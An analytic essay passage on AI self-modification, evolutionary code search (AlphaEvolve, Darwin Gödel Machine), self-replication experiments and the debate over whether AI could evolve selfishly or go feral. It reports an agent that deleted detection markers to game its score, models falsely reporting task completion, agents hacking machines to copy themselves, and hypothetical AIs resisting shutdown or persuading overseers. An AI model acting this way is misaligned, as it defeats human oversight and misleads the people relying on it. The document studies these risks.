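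The SEAL experiments give this view some support. The small model solved none of the eight ARC puzzles when it only had the examples in its context, but it solved most after training on those examples. Some abilities may therefore need new weights. A note also works only if the scaffold loads it and the model follows it, and a model can use only a limited amount of text at once.

But whether a change is made to the weights is a poor guide to whether it lasts. In the ARC experiment, each weight update was used for a single puzzle, while a file of notes can guide an agent for years. If an agent writes "ask before deleting any file" in the instructions it reads every day, its behaviour changes for as long as the line stays there. A change to the scaffold can do more, such as give the agent a new tool. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* counts changes to the weights, the scaffold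 and the way a model runs as possible self-edits.

Whether an agent changes its notes or its weights matters for oversight. An engineer can read a note, delete it and see what happens, whereas a change spread over billions of weights is hard to interpret. An agent with fixed weights may still behave differently than it did when its developers tested it, because its notes can change, but those changes are easier to find than changes to weights.

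### A thermostat and a successor

The definition of self-modification includes some very simple programs. For example, a thermostat might detect that people turn the heating down every night and rewrite its own schedule. This is self-modification because the program started the change, the new schedule lasts, and it affects later behaviour. If someone sets the thermostat to 19 degrees and it stores the number, that isn't self-modification, because the person made the change.

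The thermostat can only choose among temperatures and times that its programmer allowed for, whereas an agent that writes code can give itself abilities that nobody planned. Schmidhuber also has a stricter category, the self-modifying policy, which can change its own method of making changes. The thermostat does not qualify because its rule for updating the schedule stays the same. SEAL partly qualifies because its updates alter the weights that write the next self-edit, although the rule for applying a self-edit is fixed.

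It is harder to classify a case where a model's outputs end up in its successor's training data. OpenAI's models had a habit of mentioning goblins, which may have reached GPT-5.5 partly in this way. But the earlier model's weights didn't change, and OpenAI's staff chose the data and ran the training, so this is inheritance between models rather than self-modification.

The answer would be different if an agent chose the data and started the training run itself. It would then be building a successor, which is level 5. Whether it had modified itself would still depend on what counts as the system, because the old model could remain unchanged on disk while a product that switched to the new one behaved differently. Zweiger and colleagues describe a similar split in which one model writes the self-edits and another learns from them. The learning works much as it does in SEAL. Neither model modifies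 itself, but the pair does if we treat it as a single system.

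## Evolutionary search in which AI rewrites programs

Engineers have designed some current AI systems to run an evolutionary search over computer programs, in which a language model writes the new variants. The best-known examples are AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 to improve algorithms, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which searches over programs that are themselves coding agents. In both, programs vary, pass on most of their code and leave different numbers of descendants, so the population meets Lewontin's conditions.

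### The search loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop in its usual form:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
3. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes an edit to the parent.
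4. The software applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it.
5. A promising program goes into the archive with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

A search that kept only its best program could easily get stuck, so the archive also preserves variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the ranking depends on features such as a program's length and complexity as well as its score.

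The main difference from older evolutionary methods is in step 3. A random change to a program usually breaks it, and engineers had to write rules by hand to get better mutations. A language model can propose a change for a reason. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the task was to improve a small network that classifies images. The model added layers, explaining that the network had too few to learn complex features, and switched to a training method better suited to the larger network. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, used smaller language models and needed millions of proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands.

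To test whether evolution still helped when the model's proposals were this good, the researchers kept giving it the same starting program instead of that program's best descendants. The results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, so building on earlier successes matters even when the model proposes informed changes.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve its own prompts. The model generates instructions and background for later requests, and the software keeps these in a separate archive, where they evolve alongside the programs. Results on matrix multiplication were worse without this feature.

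### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications of single numbers to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers.

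The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be split into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks five times in succession, so the number of multiplications is multiplied by (48/49)⁵, a reduction of about 10%. However, according to a footnote in the paper, methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed for 4 × 4 matrices, though they can't be applied repeatedly to larger ones.

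AlphaEvolve found the multiplication method by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started with a standard program that uses gradient descent and improved it through 15 successive changes. The improved programs beat the best known results for 14 sizes of matrix. The researchers also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, when the record was 592.

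Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run a new job. If the job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the evolved rule gives that machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of each gets −3. If it would take 80% of the processing capacity but only 20% of the memory, the score is −5.25. The rule therefore avoids using up one resource and leaving the other stranded. Google reports that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

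In another task, AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix operation used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the model helped speed up its own training. The effect is modest, since ten such savings in a row would shorten training by less than 10%.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later uses of the system. It took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, work that had taken months before. It also raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable plan for an electricity grid from 14% to over 88%. These are the company's own figures, and outsiders can't easily check them, particularly those for internal savings.

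### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program an engineer gives it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied the same kind of search to the agent that does the rewriting. Its archive began with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, a parent agent read records of its failed and successful tasks, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The researchers' software then tested the new agent and discarded it if it no longer worked or could no longer edit code, which happened to about half of the new agents in the main experiment.

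Agents with higher scores were more likely to become parents, but so were agents with few offspring so far, and any agent in the archive could be chosen. This let the search return to agents that had looked unpromising. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, as did some ancestors of Avida's first EQU program.

The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench, which involves fixing problems in existing Python software, and Polyglot, which involves writing solutions in several programming languages. The original agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. On a sample of Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The gain on the full Polyglot test was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Such a gap is expected when researchers pick the best of many agents by its score on a few dozen tasks, because that score probably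 reflects luck as well as ability.

To see which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

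The last version, with a single line of descent and no archive to choose from, made almost no progress. Agents improved much more when the original agent made all the changes but could choose among many parents. In this experiment, selection from a varied population contributed more than self-modification, although the best results needed both.

Agents learned to replace a particular piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Some of the improvement carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% on SWE-bench in the evolved agent, compared with 19.0% in the original. But on Polyglot it scored 36.8% in the evolved agent and 35.6% in the original, so the evolved code sometimes did little to help a model it had not evolved with.

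### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the agents. During long tasks, the language model sometimes made up a test run with passing results without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the software add markers to the record whenever an agent used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. Agents could score up to 2 points, and the researchers hid the checking code from them.

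One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting imaginary tool use from its output. Another got a perfect 2 after two rounds of modification by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the check found nothing wrong, but the fault remained. The researchers found that such cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code.

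The search rewarded high scores, and removing the markers was an easier way to get one than solving the problem. This case can therefore be explained without assuming that the agent wanted to deceive anyone. The researchers caught the removal because they kept a record of every change and read the code.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Other groups have since built on both systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve that matches or beats its published results on five of nine benchmarks, using open-weight models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two systems closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent and all its descendants (its clade) are, because a mediocre agent can have excellent offspring. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task, so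 it doesn't need a separate period of evolution first.

In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make the procedure for modifying agents editable too. AIDE², a 2026 research agent that Lo and Zhao mention, also rewrites its own code and tests the results.

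### Comparing three speeds of adaptation

Lo and Zhao give a mathematical reason to expect such systems to adapt quickly. Their November 2026 paper compares Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution in the two-action model introduced earlier, where a lineage grows fastest if the fraction of its members choosing the first action equals that action's probability of success. They define a population's growth regret as the growth it loses when its members choose the first action in any other proportion. The adaptation time is the number of generations until regret falls to a chosen fraction of its starting value, and the adaptation rate is the exponential rate at which regret shrinks in the long run.

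In their numerical example, the first action used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses this action with probability 0.6, and the others still choose it with probability 0.4.

| Mechanism | What happens to the majority | Adaptation rate | Rate in the example | Generations to remove 99% of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
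| Darwinian | The better-adapted minority outgrows it | 2Δ | 0.162 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Inherited learning closes a fraction λ of its gap each generation | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | It keeps the best of n variants, then learns as above | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 6.2 |

Here Δ is the minority's growth advantage per generation, about 0.081, and λ is 0.1. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, from zero to a maximum ρ of 0.5. G measures the average gain from keeping the best variant. The example uses only one variant per generation.

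The first two results are easy to check approximately by hand. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between actual and best behaviour, so removing 99% of it means reducing the gap to a tenth of its original size. With Lamarckian learning, the majority moves from 0.4 to 0.42, then to 0.438, as the gap shrinks by 10% each generation. Since 0.9²² is about 0.1, this takes 22 generations. Under Darwinian evolution, the minority has to grow from 1 in 10,000 to 90% of the population. The logarithm of its odds rises by about 0.081 per generation, so going from −9.2 to 2.2 takes about 141 generations, close to the 145 in the simulations.

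In the agent-directed case, suppose the first variant closes 30% of the gap. The majority moves from 0.4 to 0.46, and learning then closes a tenth of what remains, taking it to 0.474. This is more progress in one generation than learning alone makes in three. Each extra variant helps less than the one before. Five per generation reduce the adaptation time from 6.2 to 4.1 generations, and twenty reduce it only to about 3.7.

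The long-run rates rank in the same order as in the table whenever λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ). In the example, this threshold is about 0.078, so learning at 0.1 is only just above it.

Much of the advantage comes from the model's assumptions. Every variant moves in the right direction, and an outside evaluator always identifies the best one, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine about half of the new agents could not even edit code. The Darwinian population has no mutation, so it depends entirely on a rare minority present from the start. The learning rate, the reach of each variant and the number of variants stay fixed across generations, so the model leaves out the feedback in which better systems become better at improving themselves. The model explains why inherited learning and informed search can be fast, but its 6.2 generations can't serve as a forecast for a real system.

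Suppose the evaluator in this model has a target of 0.7 when the best behaviour is 0.6. The majority soon settles near 0.7, where it grows about 2% less per generation than it could. The minority that behaves correctly will eventually take over, but its advantage is so small that it needs about 400 generations to reach half the population. A search that rewards the wrong thing can therefore look successful for a long time if nobody checks the results independently.

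### What people kept outside the loop

| | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, fixed during a search | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, fixed |
| Benchmark | The user writes the scoring function | The researchers chose SWE-bench and Polyglot |
| Choice of parents | Engineers wrote the rule | Researchers wrote the rule, and agents can't edit it |
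| Budget | A set amount of computing | 80 new agents, or about two weeks for SWE-bench |
| Stopping rule | The end of the computing budget | The end of the 80 rounds |

Setting up the search can take more human effort than this table suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out what to ask AlphaEvolve for. They often discovered a missing constraint only when they saw a solution that ignored it.

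A single search leaves the model's weights unchanged, but its results can affect later models. When AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training, it contributes a little to the next Gemini, which could then power a better AlphaEvolve. This longer loop depends on Google's engineers, who decide what to train and whether to adopt the evolved code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training scripts and so change their weights, but they left this out because training a model costs so much.

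### Whether these systems are nearly open-ended

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls Hyperagents and Gödel Agent "fully open-ended" because they can edit their own method of improvement. By contrast, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels see techniques like the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to evolution in which nobody sets the standard of success.

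In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that people still set the selection criterion in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because an agent's chance of having offspring depends on its performance on SWE-bench or Polyglot, benchmarks the researchers chose. He adds that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. He compares the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics, a comparison he credits to Claude.

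Boudry is right that the researchers control the selection. The agent that removed its markers shows that choosing a benchmark doesn't guarantee the result they wanted, but they could still see what had happened and discard the agent. Even if a whole population games the benchmark, researchers keep control as long as they can change it.

His reply doesn't settle whether the search is open-ended, because that depends on whether new kinds of adaptation keep appearing. Tierra levelled off even though nobody chose a benchmark for it. A breeder who kept inventing harder tasks might keep novelty going for much longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine is limited by its fixed tests. Once an agent solves every task, a further ability can't raise its score. Making the method of improvement editable doesn't remove this limit if the tasks used to judge it never change.

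Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their search as open-ended exploration, but say that in a truly open-ended process the tasks would evolve along with the agents. Even then, someone would have to decide which new tasks were worth solving, or hand that decision to another program. Eighty rounds are also too few to show whether progress would have continued, a question they leave open.

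## Self-replication and how it differs from evolution

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers' software makes every copy of an agent, so the lineage ends when they stop the program. An AI system that could copy itself onto new computers wouldn't depend on anyone in this way. Whether such a system would also evolve depends on what its copies inherit and whether the inherited differences affect how well they spread.

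### Copying a file, copying oneself and evolving

Downloading an open-weight model creates another copy of the file, but the model does nothing to produce it. People can copy a model thousands of times without running it.

In self-replication, a running system makes a working copy of itself without human help. The copy needs the weights, a computer that can run them, and the agent's scaffold. A good test is whether the copy can make another copy. An agent that moves its weights to a disk and leaves them there fails this test.

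Evolution requires a population whose members differ, so a system that makes only exact copies of itself, like the computer virus discussed earlier, could spread to a million computers without evolving. Families of open-weight models probably do evolve, although none of the models copies itself.

### When a population of copies grows

Let R be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. A population that starts with N₀ copies will, after g generations, have about

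N = N₀ × R^g

The number of copies grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Over ten generations, 100 copies become about 619 if R is 1.2 and about 11 if R is 0.8.

R depends on both how fast copies spread and how long they last. Suppose a copy tries one new device a day and succeeds one time in ten. If it lasts 12 days on average, R is 1.2, and if it lasts 8 days, R is 0.8. Owners can therefore turn growth into decline by cleaning their devices four days sooner, even if the devices are as easy to break into as before.

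An R above 1 doesn't guarantee growth from a small start. If each copy makes an average of 1.2 new copies, and the number varies randomly according to a Poisson distribution, a line that begins with one copy has about a 69% chance of dying out. R also falls as the population grows, because more of the devices that copies reach already host one. An R of 1.2 drops to 1 once a sixth of the suitable devices are occupied.

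The formula assumes that all copies spread equally well. Inherited differences can change the outcome, even for a population that is dying out. If a population has 99 copies with an R of 0.8 and one variant with an R of 1.2, the total falls on average from 100 to about 17 after ten generations, while the variant's share rises from 1% to 37%. Around the twelfth generation, the population starts to grow again. Defenders who tracked only the total might wrongly conclude during the decline that they had stopped the spread.

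### Testing the parts of the process

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* splits replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running without people regaining control. Models attempt its 20 kinds of task in a closed environment that simulates many outside services.

In the first results, from 2025, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The measure is lenient, because a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. Models could already use the websites of companies that rent out computers, but they failed completely at an identity check that required a convincing fake ID. They also struggled to set up copies that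 would keep running.

The Institute says that a model that can't do all these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but it doesn't claim that a model that can would succeed at the whole process. Errors add up over a long task. If replication took ten steps and a model completed each with 90% reliability, it would finish all ten only about 35% of the time. Low scores may also understate what the models can do, because they sometimes reported finishing a task without doing anything, or refused to continue after identifying the environment as a simulation.

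### Tests of the whole process

Researchers at Fudan University in China made an early claim of complete replication in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that a model from Meta made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and one from Alibaba did so in nine. The researchers had told the models to replicate and given them the tools to do it. The models didn't have to break into another computer, so the test gives little evidence of whether they could spread where people were trying to stop them.

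Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, set a harder task in May 2026. An agent had to break into another machine, install a model there with a copy of the agent's scaffold and prompt, and start it.

| Model doing the copying | Model it copied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 6–19% |

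Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in the table, 81%, but it copied an open-weight Qwen model, not itself. The Qwen agent would then have to make the next copy, at its own lower success rate, so the 81% figure doesn't measure self-replication.

The two lower rows do describe models copying themselves, and Palisade showed that a copy could make further copies. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a run in which Qwen3.6-27B spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each successful move took about 50 minutes. The best success rate on this kind of task had risen from 6% to 81% in a year.

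These rates aren't values of R, because a copy can try many targets. If a copy had time for four attempts and succeeded in a third of them, R would be about 1.3. But as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* explains, the researchers told the models to replicate and had them target deliberately weak systems. Copies would succeed less often against real targets and have less time before defenders stopped them.

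Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, makes a similar criticism in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He accepts that the research has value but expects much less impressive results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He says that sending 100 gigabytes through a network for every new machine would be very conspicuous. This is a serious obstacle for large models but less so for small ones. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes and one with 9 billion takes up 18, and quantisation shrinks both further.

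### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

Anthropic investigated whether small models could spread without a data centre. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) considers household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, which often have weak security. Zhou and Freeman argue that a replicator on such devices would be hard to shut down because there would be no central machine to switch off.

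The devices can run a fairly capable model together, but only very slowly. According to The Geek's *Anthropic использовала подход Яндекса для изучения угроз распространения ИИ*, a Russian news report, the researchers ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens (a page or two of text) would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on such hardware to take days to double in number.

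Another Russian report, *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), describes the replication test. The researchers tested whether a model could get AI software working on a device it had never seen. They left out the step of breaking into the device, because earlier work had shown that small models could do that. A model with 9 billion weights got the software working on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when combining them.

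The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole simplified process. GLM-5.2 did so on all eight devices of a test network in four out of five runs. However, The Geek reports that the devices were virtual and that GLM-5.2 ran on a server separate from the ones it was spreading to. This is closer to installing software on other machines than to a system reproducing itself, although an AI model did the installing.

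Anthropic acknowledges that it has not shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices (Gulf News, *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*) or through commercial data centres (The Korea Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026).

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance in these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They add that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". The forecast covers what a model can do in a simplified test, not whether R will exceed 1 on the real internet, which also depends on how many devices are vulnerable and how quickly people clean them.

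*Anthropic предупреждает* cites Mirai, a conventional botnet (a network of hijacked devices), from which internet providers cleared 92% of infections within 14 days by isolating affected networks. If they removed infections at a steady rate, a device would stay infected for about five and a half days on average. As a rough estimate, a replicator facing the same response would keep growing only if its doubling time before removals were less than about four days. The "doubling time of days" that Zhou and Freeman describe could be shorter or longer than that.

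Even a very large network would have limited computing power. *Anthropic предупреждает* gives the example of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 2 million devices. Their combined power would equal only about 40 specialised AI chips, a tiny fraction of what developers use to train a leading model. A replicator on household devices could therefore be a lasting nuisance, or worse, even if it couldn't train a better successor.

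Security experts disagreed about how seriously to take the work. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dismissed the idea that running a small model on cheap TVs is a security crisis. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, he called the post an interesting technical paper with some "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried because an AI worm could improvise new ways to hijack devices.

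Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider the scenario because AI systems have recently acted outside their limits. But she told Geo News, in *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), that nobody knows how likely it is. Her view fits the evidence best. Martin is right that the tests don't show a present crisis, but Palisade's results improved so quickly in a year that the limits of today's small models offer little reassurance about next year's.

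### What a copy could pass on

For a spreading population to evolve, copies would need to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect R. Accidental errors in the weights are unlikely to create these differences, since computers copy files very accurately. But a replicator could change its weights on purpose. It might quantise itself to fit on a smaller device, and copies made from that device would inherit the rounded weights. It might also fine-tune itself, although this takes much more computing power than running the model.

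Changes to the weights would last only if each copy passed on its own version. Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator might instead download its weights again from a public library. Every new copy would then start from the original file, without any changes its parent had made to the weights.

Text is easier to change than weights. In Palisade's test, the new copy received the agent's prompt along with its scaffold. If an agent reworded a line about how many machines to try, its copies would follow the new line and could pass it on. Differences could build up this way even if every copy had identical weights.

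*Anthropic предупреждает* reports an Anthropic simulation in which each copy left its descendants notes on what had worked and failed. The success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones. This is Lamarckian inheritance, because the descendants received what their ancestors had learned.

The improvement doesn't by itself show natural selection, because the added notes could account for the whole gain. Researchers could check by choosing the parents at random. If success still reached 84%, selection had contributed nothing. Either way, the experiment shows that copies with fixed weights can get better at spreading from one generation to the next. In a real outbreak, the more successful copies would also leave more descendants, so selection would be likely to add to the effect. (What it would favour beyond the ability to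 spread is a separate question.)

### Personas that users pass on

Some text leads people to copy it. A chain letter that asks each reader to send ten copies will spread if more than one reader in ten obeys, because each letter then produces more than one new letter on average. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas that seem to spread in a similar way. Users post prompts and other text they wrote with a persona, and someone who pastes that text into another chatbot may get a similar persona.

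Such a persona is a weaker replicator than an agent that copies itself. It needs one person to post the prompt, another to use it, and a company to run the model. Users can edit the prompt, and some versions may attract more users, so evolution is possible in principle. But the company can change or retire the model, after which the same prompt may produce a different character or none.

The evidence that these personas replicate is weak. Lopez relies mainly on users' online posts, which show that similar personas appeared in many conversations but not how each one started. Users could get similar personas independently because they are all talking to the same model. To show copying, researchers would need to trace particular prompts from one user to the next. Evidence of selection would also require finding that some versions spread more because of differences that later versions kept.

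### Whether it has happened outside tests

As of the end of October 2026, nobody appears to have documented a self-sustaining, changing population of AI copies outside tests. In May, O'Reilly said that malware had been copying itself for decades, but that as far as he knew nobody had released malware that spreads using its own language model. Anthropic's experiments in October took place under controlled conditions. In other incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded the limits their developers had set, but breaking out of a test environment isn't reproduction.

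A single escaped copy wouldn't show that such a population exists, and neither would a large botnet of identical copies. Investigators would need to find copies that kept replacing those that people removed, without an operator's help. They would then have to compare the weights, prompts and notes on many devices, work out which copies came from which, and check whether inherited differences explained why some lines had spread further than others.

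## Selection by breeders and selection without them

If AI systems copied themselves outside anyone's control, natural selection would favour whatever helped them spread, which may be quite different from what people favour when they choose which systems to copy. Biologists make a similar distinction between domesticated and feral animals, usually by who controls their reproduction. Farmers decide which cows breed, so cows are domesticated. Most house cats choose their own mates, so their domestication is incomplete. Animals that escape and breed without people have gone feral. Lewontin's conditions can hold in all these cases, so even if AI does evolve by natural selection, we can't predict what it will become from that fact alone.

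### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Boudry and Friederich trace the worry about evolving machines back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who speculated in 1863 that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The best-known modern version comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in three steps:

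1. AI systems will vary, pass on their traits and compete.
2. Competition will favour selfish traits.
3. Selection will therefore favour AI over people.

He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that, intentionally or not, helps something spread its own information, often at the expense of others. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

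To support the first step, Hendrycks argues that there will be many different AI agents because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. He expects new agents to resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions or reuse their data and designs. He also expects more accurate or efficient agents to spread further.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet these minimal conditions, but they deny that it evolves as wild animals do. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich also accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He first uses Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

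The criticism is fair, but Hendrycks does try to connect the two senses of selection. He argues that competition will weaken people's control until blind selection takes over. His case therefore depends heavily on whether blind selection does take over.

### Whether competition favours selfish traits

Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and another that a company has built into its daily operations. The company is more likely to keep the second. He also imagines a business that changes its AI agents' instruction from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". These agents have more options than a law-abiding competitor's, so they may do better and spread.

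Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its successors learned by playing against themselves, and language models then acquired abilities their developers had not expected. He argues that at each stage developers gave up some understanding and control for better performance.

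Boudry and Friederich reply that breeding can favour the opposite of selfishness. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and they often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Other breeders have produced dogs for fighting. The result depends on what the breeders want, so something domesticated is not necessarily safe. A military AI that people select for its ability to kill would still be domesticated if they controlled its reproduction.

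They also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

These comparisons are only partly reassuring. Passengers have an interest in not crashing, and a crash is hard to hide. A company whose AI agent breaks the rules may profit while someone else is harmed, and the victim may never learn the cause. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has many uses and its workings are opaque. They point out that breeders managed without understanding genetics, though some of their potato varieties turned poisonous.

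Hendrycks's example of a system that is hard to switch off also shows that selection by breeders can weaken control. A manager might foresee the risk and still keep the system because replacing it would cost too much.

### From selfish AI to AI over people

The third step relies on AI's advantages over people. Hendrycks estimates that computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons, so a mind running at that speed could do about 11 days of thinking in one second. AI agents could produce several generations in minutes, while a human generation takes decades. He expects selfish agents to talk their overseers into giving them more freedom, and eventually to design their own successors. The original developers' intentions would then matter less and less.

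Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would become dangerous if they competed blindly for survival and resources over many generations. But they doubt that highly intelligent systems would leave their evolution to blind selection. They think such systems would probably plan their own improvements, as engineers plan them now. Lo and Zhao credit a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin with a similar prediction, that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves.

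This is a good objection to the claim that blind selection will make advanced AI selfish. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because an AI that planned its own successors could choose standards that people wouldn't accept.

### Evolvable AI and the exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they say it may soon emerge from current trends. In their breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect ecosystem selection to produce cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems, as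 it did in Tierra.

Evolvable AI wouldn't need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. The press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates much more intelligent animals. It adds that AI and people depend on some of the same resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually take some that people need.

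Evolvable AI might also adapt quickly by borrowing from unrelated systems. Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by taking in genes from other lineages. According to Open Forum, the paper suggests that a language model could similarly work out which ability it needed to survive, then find code for it. Borrowing makes selection a poorer explanation of where a trait came from, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but it could still help the trait spread.

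Boudry first replied in an essay, and Quillette published a version of it as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). PNAS published a condensed version in July, alongside a short rejoinder from Müller and his colleagues.

### Breeding for ability

Müller and his colleagues think comparing AI systems to farm animals is misleading. Farmers select cattle for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't help the cattle escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more able system may be better at deceiving people or avoiding control.

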